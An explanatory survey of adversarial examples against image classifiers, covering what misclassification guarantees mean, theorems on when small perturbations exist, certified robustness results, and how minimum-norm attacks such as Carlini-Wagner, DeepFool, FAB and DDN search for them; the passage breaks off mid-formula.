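# Adversarial examples with guaranteed misclassification, and whether people can perceive them

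## What is an adversarial example, and what can be guaranteed about it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network misclassifies it. The alteration is meant to leave the input's true content unchanged. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values. People comparing two such pictures often see no difference.

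People were making adversarial examples before the term existed. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the practice to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, fooled spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. These edits could be large, and a spammer could even rewrite every character. Interest in tiny changes dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks fail on images altered so slightly that people can barely see the change, if at all. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data.

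Adversarial examples matter for security, but also for learning how a system behaves at its worst. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that random testing is a poor way to learn this. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone who deliberately searches for it may find it at once.

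### The vocabulary

A classifier takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. The network receives an image as a list of numbers, called components, with one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From these it computes a score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and are treated as probabilities. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie and the predicted class changes. To change the prediction, an attack has to move the input across this boundary.

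In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the network should output, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast each output changes as each component of the input changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, sometimes only the final label.

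The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and there are four common ways to measure its size. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm despite its name, counts the components that changed, regardless of how much. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single component. L0 is ambiguous for colour images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while some earlier work counts each colour value separately, so one altered pixel can count as up to three changes.

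### Two problems, and an example small enough to solve by hand

An attacker can set out to solve either of two problems. One is to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y, with x + δ a valid input,

where x is the original, y its true class, δ the perturbation and C(·) the network's prediction. For a targeted attack the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen class. The other problem fixes a budget ε and accepts any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that causes an error. The smallest-perturbation problem is the more informative of the two, since its solution settles the budget question for every ε at once. It is also hard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that it is NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier (no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time as the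 network grows), so practical attacks only approximate the answer, and sometimes overestimate it drastically.

For a linear classifier, though, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary can be computed exactly with one formula. Suppose an input has three components and the wrong class trails the right one by a margin of 2. Suppose also that the components have weights (4, −3, 0), so raising the first by 1 gains the wrong class 4 points, raising the second by 1 loses it 3, and changing the third has no effect. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the first two components, the attacker needs 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ = 2 to reach the boundary, and slightly more to cross it. In the form that Croce and Hein use, the distance to a linear boundary is the margin divided by the norm of the weights that is dual to the norm measuring the perturbation. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L-infinity are duals of each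 other. The weights here have an L2 norm of 5, an L1 norm of 7 and an L-infinity norm of 4.

| Norm of the perturbation | Smallest size | A perturbation that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (0.32, −0.24, 0) |
| L-infinity | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | (2/7, −2/7, 0) |
| L1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| L0 | 1 component | (0.5, 0, 0) |

The smallest change therefore depends on the norm used to measure it. Under L-infinity, the attacker spreads the change evenly over every component that has any effect. Under L1 or L0, it is better to put the whole change on the component that affects the output most, and saliency maps are one way to find such components in a real network.

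If no component may change by more than 0.3, the first can supply only 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 of the required 2, and the second must supply the remaining 0.8 by decreasing by 0.8/3, or about 0.27. The L0 answer therefore rises from 1 to 2. If the cap is below 2/7, no perturbation works, however many components change.

### Why one step in the right direction may not be enough

Szegedy and colleagues had worked on the smallest-perturbation problem, under L2, with a general-purpose optimiser that was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method:

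x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, which training reduces, and θ stands for the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether increasing each component of the input would increase the loss. The method uses only the gradient's signs and moves every component by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. The L-infinity row of the table shows this change for the three-component example.

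Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method and explained why such small changes have such a large effect. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n while the perturbation's L-infinity size stays at ε, and images have thousands of components.

For logistic regression, which has a single linear boundary, the step is exactly the most damaging one within the budget. On a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The remaining 1% of digits were too far from the boundary for any change within the budget to cause a misclassification.

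With a deep network the direction can be wrong too, because the formula treats a curved function as straight. At the same ε, a maxout network (a type of deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training, which adds altered digits with their correct labels to the training data, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the vulnerability to networks being too linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and there were more joins along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along a random direction, with the original and its altered version on different pieces.

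Even when every step length is tried, the method is bad at producing a particular wrong class, though it is good at causing some error. Carlini and Wagner tested it with randomly chosen target classes. Some step length worked for 42% of attempts on MNIST (handwritten digits), 51% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 2% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). When any wrong class counted, the method succeeded on every ImageNet photograph they tried.

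### Four things "guaranteed" can mean

The easiest way to guarantee misclassification is to run the finished input through the network and check that it gets the wrong label. This works for any attack, including the fast gradient sign method, as long as failures are discarded. The input tested should be the image as saved, because an image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, while most attacks compute with continuous numbers. Saving the image therefore rounds the perturbation, and a change smaller than half a level, about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, disappears. Carlini and Wagner found perturbations small enough for this to matter, so they rounded each image, adjusted one pixel at a time to restore any misclassification that rounding had undone, and only then counted successes. The guarantee also covers only the network tested, since transfer to other networks is common but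 not guaranteed.

A method can also guarantee in advance that, given enough budget, it will return a misclassified input. The boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues does this by starting from an input that the network already labels as the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, it draws random pixels until the network outputs something other than the true class. For a targeted attack, it can start from any image that the network assigns to the target class. It then moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label is still one the attacker wants, so the final input is misclassified too. The attack uses only the network's final label, not its gradients. The guarantee doesn't cover how close the final input is to the original.

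A guarantee is stronger than a perfect success rate in tests. Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, counting a success no matter how large the change had to be. But their search gives up once an internal constant passes a fixed limit, so the method doesn't rule out failure on another image.

An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed easily, because if every pixel may move by the full range from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace the picture with a picture of something else. Failure at such a budget therefore shows that the attack was not run properly. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applies this test to AI-Guardian, a published defence. The defence's evaluation claimed that attacks stayed below 30% success at an L-infinity budget of 2.0, twice the range of pixel values, which is too low for any correctly run attack.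 A new attack reached 92% targeted success at a budget of 0.25.

The guarantee of success has one condition, which is that at least one valid input must already get the label the attacker wants. Practical classifiers nearly always meet it, since they were built to output each of their classes for some input. The linear example shows how limits on the input can make an attack harder or impossible. If the original is (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) and every component must stay between 0 and 1, the first component can rise by only 0.2, so the second has to fall by 0.4, and the smallest L2 change grows from 0.4 to about 0.45. Solving the problem without the limits and trimming the result afterwards would fail, because (0.32, −0.24, 0) trims to (0.2, −0.24, 0), which gains only 1.52 of the needed 2. If the original is instead (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), with the margin still at 2, no attack can succeed. Even moving to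 the corner (1, 0, 0.5), the nearest valid point to the boundary, gains only 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.7. This classifier gives every valid input the same label, so no budget is large enough.

Proving that no smaller perturbation exists is much harder. An adversarial example at distance 0.4 shows that the smallest distance is at most 0.4, but failing to find a closer one doesn't prove that none exists. Gradient-based search settles into a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but may not be the best overall. A "minimum-norm attack" therefore looks for the smallest perturbation but may not find it. Proving that a distance is the minimum requires a complete verifier, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used one to determine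 the smallest distance to within 0.001 on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

The last kind of guarantee covers many inputs at once. The network is guaranteed to misclassify either every input in some region or at least a stated share of the inputs drawn from some distribution. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a "universal" attack as a single change that fools the model on all or most inputs. An attack guaranteed to work on only a share of a distribution can still fail on the image the attacker cares about.

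All four guarantees concern the label the network outputs, not what a person sees. Brendel and colleagues note in a footnote that their algorithm counts an input as "adversarial" once it meets the attacker's criterion, even if the network's answer makes perfect sense to a human. A targeted run may well start from a real, correctly labelled picture of the target class. The small budget is supposed to keep the true content fixed. The 2019 evaluation guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledges that this assumes small changes under the chosen measure do not change the true class. Experiments with people are needed to test whether that assumption holds for actual viewers.

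Carlini and Wagner's results on images of digits were an early hint that whether people notice the change depends on how its size is measured. Their L0 and L2 attacks both succeeded on every image, so they are equally good by any test of the network's output. But Carlini and Wagner described almost all of the L2 results as visually indistinguishable from the originals, and the L0 changes as noticeable. One of the few L2 exceptions was a 7 altered so that the network classified it as a 6.

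## Does a small misclassifying change always exist?

Several theorems prove that for networks with random weights, there is almost always a small change to the input that flips the answer. But for some trained networks, a computer can prove that no change below a stated size causes an error on a given image.

### Why a function of many inputs is easy to flip

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a linear score with random weights. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 components (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). For simplicity, let every component have size 1 and let a coin toss make each weight +1 or −1. The score is then a sum of 3,072 terms of +1 or −1, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about √3,072 ≈ 55, positive or negative. An attacker who knows the weights can move every component by δ in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. These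 shifts add up to 3,072δ, so δ = 55/3,072 ≈ 0.018 is enough to reach the boundary. Each component changes by 1.8% of its size, and the L2 length of the whole change is 1.8% of the input's.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the amount an attacker can shift the score grows with the number of inputs. The score itself grows only with the square root of that number.

The attacker generally needs an L2 change of about ‖x‖/√d, up to constants, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Some draws of the weights give a larger score than the typical one, but about 95% give less than twice as much, so a change of 3.6% covers those. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) note in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a random linear function very probably needs a change of this order, rather than a much smaller one. Since ‖x‖/√d is also the root-mean-square size of a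 single component, the whole perturbation is about as long as one typical pixel value, spread over the entire image.

### From linear functions to random networks

In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extended the argument to ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a single output whose sign gives the class. Each layer must be much narrower than the one before it. For any fixed nonzero input x with d dimensions, some change of size about ‖x‖/√d, times a logarithmic factor, flips the output's sign with probability approaching 1 as the dimensions grow. Gradient flow, which moves the input continuously in the direction that changes the output fastest, finds this change. These networks are untrained,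 so "misclassification" here only means that the predicted class changes.

The proof compares the size of the output with its slope. If a typical input component has size 1, the output is at most about √(ln d), which is 2.8 for d = 3,072. The slope stays above some constant throughout a region whose radius is a multiple of √(ln d), so following the slope for that distance takes the output through zero. The hard part is showing that the slope doesn't shrink too much. While the same neurons stay switched on, the network is a product of matrices, and moving the input a short distance switches off only a few of the neurons that were firmly on. The narrowing layers help because a matrix with far more columns than rows can lose many columns and still change its output in every direction.

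Two theorems from 2018, one by Fawzi and colleagues and one by Shafahi and colleagues, had instead explained adversarial examples by how the inputs are distributed. If inputs spread out over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, most of them lie close to a boundary whatever the classifier. Daniely and Schacham object that people solve these tasks without such errors, so the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists but the network isn't one. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, add that natural images may fill only a tiny part of the region that a network assigns to their class. If they lie deep inside it, we can't infer anything about them from the geometry of the whole region.

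Later proofs dropped the requirement that layers narrow. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers networks of constant depth whose layer widths are polynomially related, meaning that no width exceeds a fixed power of another. Adversarial examples exist in these networks because a random network is very close to linear within a fairly large ball around the input. By 2023, another proof needed no condition on width.

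All of these results concerned fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In 2025 Daniely proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, but the proof placed them farther from the input than necessary and gave no way to find them. In February 2026 Daniely and Mehalel solved both problems by proving that, for a fixed input with no component larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the output for at least 95% of random draws of the weights.

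Their argument for gradient flow is short. Suppose the output is at most 1 in size, the slope at the input is at least 1, and the slope changes by no more than a third within a distance of 2. Then the slope stays at least 2/3, so following the flow for a distance of 2 moves the output by at least 4/3, which is enough to flip its sign. The proof for a single step is a more technical version of the same argument.

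The theorem requires constant depth, a number of channels (values per position) that doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which admits smoothed versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. The constant step length amounts to ‖x‖/√d only if most components are well away from zero, which isn't true of a white digit on a black background when black pixels are stored as zeros. The constant also depends on the architecture, so the theorem gives no percentage for a particular network. The theorem covers only two classes, where any wrong answer is also the one the attacker wants.

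### Reaching any class by changing a few components

Shamir and colleagues studied the harder case of targeted errors and measured the change under L0, which counts the input components altered. Their argument doesn't need random weights, so it also applies to trained networks. They conclude that changing about m components should be enough to cause any targeted error in a network with m classes.

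An attacker starts with an image x and any input y that the network assigns to the target class. As the input moves in a straight line from x to y, the network's m output scores follow a path from x's scores to y's. The attacker tries to reproduce this path by changing only m components of x. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so near x an m × m matrix maps small changes in those components to changes in the scores. Inverting the matrix gives the change that moves the scores a little way along the path. At the edge of each linear piece, the attacker switches to the next matrix and continues until the scores equal y's. The final L0 distance from x is at most m, even if the components changed thousands of times along the way, because L0 counts each changed component once.

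The procedure can get stuck at an edge when the matrix on the far side gives a direction that leads straight back. One extra component gives enough freedom to get past, which brings the count to m + 1. Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy. By altering the same 11 of 784 pixels in different ways, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other digits. In the example whose scores they print, all ten scores matched the target's to two decimals. They found no solution with 10 pixels.

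This explanation is an incomplete proof. It assumes that the matrices are invertible, which is almost certain for real numbers of infinite precision. It doesn't rule out that the steps keep shrinking and converge before reaching the goal. It also lets components take any real value, so Shamir and colleagues warn that it doesn't apply directly to images.

Daniely and Schacham show how much the missing limit matters. Suppose each input component lies between −1 and 1, and a linear classifier has weights of at most 1/√d in size and a score of at least 1. With d = 784, moving one component by a given amount shifts the score by at most 1/28 of that amount, so bringing the score to zero takes changes that total at least 28. An attacker who changes only 11 components would have to move at least one of them by 28/11 ≈ 2.5, but the valid range is only 2 wide. The attacker must therefore change at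 least 14 components, and usually more.

### What survives training

Theorems about random weights don't cover networks after training. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks of two to eight layers that told odd digits from even ones. They scaled the digits to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and used gradient descent to search for adversarial examples starting from 1,000 of them. For most of the 1,000, they found one within a few units. This is roughly the distance the theory suggests, even though the networks' hidden layers all had 100 neurons and didn't narrow as the theorem requires.

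Nobody had trained these networks to resist attack. Certified training aims to produce networks whose resistance can be proved, and it shows that the random-weight results don't extend to every trained network.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) gave an early method for proving that no change within the budget causes a misclassification. The outputs that the network can produce from inputs within the budget form a complicated shape, so the method encloses them in a larger, simpler one by replacing each neuron's bent response with a triangle that contains it. If no point in the larger shape gets a wrong label, no altered input within the budget does either. If some point does, the test is inconclusive, because that point may not correspond to any real input. Training then minimises the worst loss over the larger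 shape.

On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits, and they proved that no attack could raise its error above 5.82%. The strongest attack they tried raised it to 4.11%. For a normally trained network, the same method gave a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee, and the attack raised the error to 81.68%. Certified training took five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training, and didn't scale to ImageNet.

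### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any error within the budget. Most current L-infinity methods train with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. For the three-component example with weights (4, −3, 0) and a margin of 2, the lowest possible margin under a budget ε is 2 − 7ε, so the proof succeeds for every ε below 2/7, which is exactly the size of the smallest misclassifying L-infinity change. In deeper networks, the intervals become too wide because they don't account for how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1.

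Networks trained on tighter bounds do worse, apparently because the loss is less smooth and harder to minimise. The best recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, then run a slower, more exact verifier on the trained network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also train the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". The table gives their results. TinyImageNet and the reduced ImageNet both contain photographs of 64 × 64 pixels.

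| Images | L-infinity budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | Melis and colleagues |
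| ImageNet, reduced | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma |

So on MNIST, a small misclassifying change usually doesn't exist. Moving every pixel by 1/28 ≈ 0.036 or less can typically flip a random linear function of 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 (ignoring the limits on pixel values). The certified network provably withstands changes eight times as large on 94% of the test digits.

Photographs are much harder to certify. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, plain interval training certifies 35.28% of images, and the newer method improves on this by about half a point. SortNet, which has a specialised architecture, reaches 40.39%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at this perturbation size.

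Certified networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. The teacher for the 8/255 network classifies 73.55% of them correctly, 20 points more than the certified student. But Melis and colleagues couldn't verify any of the first ten images for any of their teachers within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma's teachers had a certified accuracy between 0% and 1.2% on three of four benchmarks, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. A missing proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. A standard set of attacks failed on 42% of images for the 8/255 teacher. For the student, the attacks failed on 36.69% of images and 35.84% were certified, so fewer than 1% are undecided.

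Under L2, another kind of proof takes less computation. If a network's output can change by at most K times the length of the input change, no change shorter than |f(x)|/K can flip the sign of the score f(x). Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid K, but it is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds networks from operations that mostly preserve distances and never increase them, so K = 1. These networks have one to two billion parameters, while earlier ones of this kind rarely exceeded 32 million, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet is up to 8 points higher at a radius of 1.

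On CIFAR-10, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 81.6% accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracies of 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% at L2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). A random linear function typically changes sign at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, which is 0.5 for an image whose typical component is 0.5, so even the largest of these radii is smaller than that distance. Results on CIFAR-10 also show the trade-off with accuracy. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), one training setup gives over 90% accuracy but certifies no images at radius 36/255, while another gives 74% accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy.

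Randomised smoothing gives L2 certificates for almost any classifier by adding Gaussian noise to the input many times and returning the most frequent answer. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state the radius, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019:

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most frequent answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. In practice, p_a and p_b are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability. It covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

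Each of these certificates holds for one norm and one radius. The CIFAR-10 network with 70.6% certified accuracy under L2 is only 21.0% accurate when attacked under L-infinity at 8/255. The networks in the table are still piecewise linear, so Shamir and colleagues' argument about unrestricted changes to a few components applies to them as it does to any other ReLU network. Wong and Kolter point to attacks that no small norm bound covers, such as rotating the image or wearing special glasses that defeat face recognition.

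## How do attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error?

Networks not trained to resist attack can usually be made to misclassify an input with a small change, but an attacker still has to find that change. The formula that gives the smallest change for a linear classifier doesn't work for deep networks, because their decision boundaries curve. Attacks that are allowed to change every component of the input handle this in four main ways: they penalise changes that don't cause an error, treat the boundary as flat, adjust the limit on the change's size as they search, or start from an input that is already misclassified and work back towards the original.

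### Penalising failure

"The network must output class t" is an awkward condition for an optimiser. The label jumps at the boundary and stays constant everywhere else, so it has no slope to follow. Penalty methods drop the condition and minimise a sum instead:

d(x, x′) + c · g(x′), with x′ a valid input.

Here d is the size of the change, g is large when the network is far from outputting t, and the constant c sets the weight of g relative to d.

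In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the training loss for class t as g. They minimised the sum with a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. They multiplied the size term by c instead of the loss, so the smallest change comes from the largest c that still produces class t, although the paper's text calls for the smallest c. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate low points), but a network's loss generally isn't.

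The search found changes far more damaging than random ones. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every training digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none.

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but replaced the loss with a function of the logits Z:

g(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 ).

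This is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, and it counts as zero once the target is ahead. In the three-component linear example, with weights (4, −3, 0) and a margin of 2, the attacker minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(2 − 4δ₁ + 3δ₂, 0).

With c = 0.1, the minimum is at (0.2, −0.15, 0), which gains only 1.25 of the required 2, so the attack fails. With c = 0.16, the minimum is at (0.32, −0.24, 0), which is the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary. Every larger c gives the same minimum, because the penalty is zero past the boundary and moving further only makes the change larger.

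In a deep network, setting c too high can produce a larger change than necessary, because the first steps go wherever g falls fastest, regardless of distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. They therefore search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the smallest they could get with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

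This search takes a lot of computation because the best c varies so much between images and each value tried needs its own optimisation. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the attack on MNIST and found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. When Carlini and Wagner compared designs, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps for each.

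The comparison covered seven choices of g. With random target classes on MNIST, the logit version succeeded every time, while the same formula computed from softmax probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. Carlini and Wagner attribute the gap to how the target's probability changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's logit rises roughly linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. For one function based on probabilities, they report an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A c large enough to change the image at the start of the search is then about half a million times too large by the end.

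The image must also stay valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. Resetting out-of-range pixels after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and optimise over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image.

The attack needs another adjustment for L-infinity. The gradient of this distance acts only on the largest change, so the search shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, and then does the reverse. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

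Penalty methods can guarantee misclassification only by checking each finished image, because the best result the search finds for a given penalty weight c may still not be labelled as the target class t.

### Treating the boundary as flat

A network's logits are smooth enough that a linear function approximates them well near any given input. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this to avoid the search over c. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest point on the approximation's decision boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes.

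With two classes, if f is the score whose sign gives the class, each step is

r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

DeepFool is an untargeted attack, so an error toward any wrong class counts as success. With two classes and a linear score, one step lands exactly on the boundary. With more classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the margin by the L2 norm of the margin's gradient, then moves toward the nearest. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. A class with a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 5 is 0.4 away, but one with a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 10 is only 0.3 away.

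DeepFool's steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 length. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, it was 20%, compared with 25% for the method of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per digit, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than four seconds.

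DeepFool stops at the first misclassified input it finds, even if a closer one exists. Suppose an input has a single component x that may take any value, the true class leads by 4 − x², and the original is x = 1. At x = 1 the lead is 3 and its slope is −2, so the linear approximation puts the boundary at 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. At 2.5 the lead is −2.25, so the label has changed and the method stops. The true boundary is at x = 2, so a change of just over 1 would have been enough.

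Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It also isn't guaranteed to finish. With two classes, it is a form of Newton's method for solving equations, which can move back and forth forever around a low point where the margin stays above zero. Rony and colleagues ran the attack with a limit of 100 iterations. If the loop ends by itself, the label has changed, but the attacker should still check the image after trimming and rounding.

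The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein also linearises the network, but it keeps returning to the question of how far it is from the original. Each iteration has these steps:

1. Linearise the network at the current point and pick the class whose approximate boundary is nearest.
2. Find the closest points on this flat boundary to the current point and to the original, considering only valid images.
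3. Move to a weighted average of the two, with a small extra push across the boundary. The original's share is capped at 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the approximation is only reliable near the current point.
4. If the new point is misclassified, save it if it is the closest so far. Then go 10% of the way back to the original and continue.

Step 2 considers only valid images, which avoids the failure that trimming caused in the linear example. For L1, L2 and L-infinity, computing the exact solution takes about as long as sorting the components. If no valid point reaches the flat boundary, FAB moves to the valid corner nearest to it.

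If we leave out the extra push, FAB also reaches 2.5 first in the one-component example. It saves this point and steps back to 2.35, where the lead is about −1.52 and the slope is −4.7. The new approximation therefore puts the boundary at about 2.03. That point is still misclassified, so one more iteration has shrunk the change from 1.5 to 1.03.

After its last iteration, FAB runs three more search steps along the line between the original and its best result. Each step uses the margins at both ends to estimate where the label changes, tests that point, and keeps it as the new result only if it is misclassified. FAB can also restart from random points near the original. Croce and Hein tested these additions separately on an adversarially trained MNIST network and found that each contributed to the improvement over DeepFool. FAB returns only points that the network misclassified when tested,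 but it can finish without finding any.

### Adjusting the budget after each success or failure

The search is easier when the attacker has a fixed budget for the size of the change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss, then pulls the point back inside the budget if it has left. This doesn't work for finding the smallest change, because there is no simple way to pull a point back into the region the model mislabels. Rony and colleagues therefore solve a series of fixed-budget problems, changing the budget between steps.

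The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack starts with an L2 budget of 1. At each step, it moves a set distance along the loss gradient and rescales the perturbation so that its length equals the budget. It multiplies the budget by 1 − γ for the next step if the current point is misclassified, and by 1 + γ if not. Because the gradient determines only the perturbation's direction and not its length, the attack doesn't need a tuned constant c to balance perturbation size against misclassification. It returns the misclassified point it has visited that is closest to the original input.

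The linear example shows how the attack approaches the boundary, which is 0.4 away. Take γ = 0.05 and ignore the limits on pixel values. The original is correctly classified, so the budget first rises to 1.05. It then falls by 5% per step until the nineteenth cut takes it to 0.396, which is too small. The budget rises to 0.416, where the attack succeeds, falls to 0.395, where it fails, and rises to 0.415. A rise followed by a cut multiplies the budget by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful sizes shrink by 0.25% every two steps. After 32 of these steps, the smallest successful size is 0.4007.

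DDN took less than 10 minutes to run an untargeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, while Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack took over 35 hours. Rony and colleagues wanted this speed mainly for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples at every stage of training. In one of their examples, a change with an L2 norm of 0.7 makes a network label a curly-coated retriever as a microwave.

DDN works only under L2. It always stretches the perturbation to the full budget, which hampers the search under other norms, especially those that favour few changes. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends DDN's approach to L0, L1 and L-infinity. Its attack, fast minimum-norm (FMN), shortens perturbations that exceed the budget and leaves shorter ones alone.

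FMN also chooses its budget more carefully. Until it has found an error, it estimates the distance still to go from the margin and its gradient:

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + margin / ‖∇margin‖_q,

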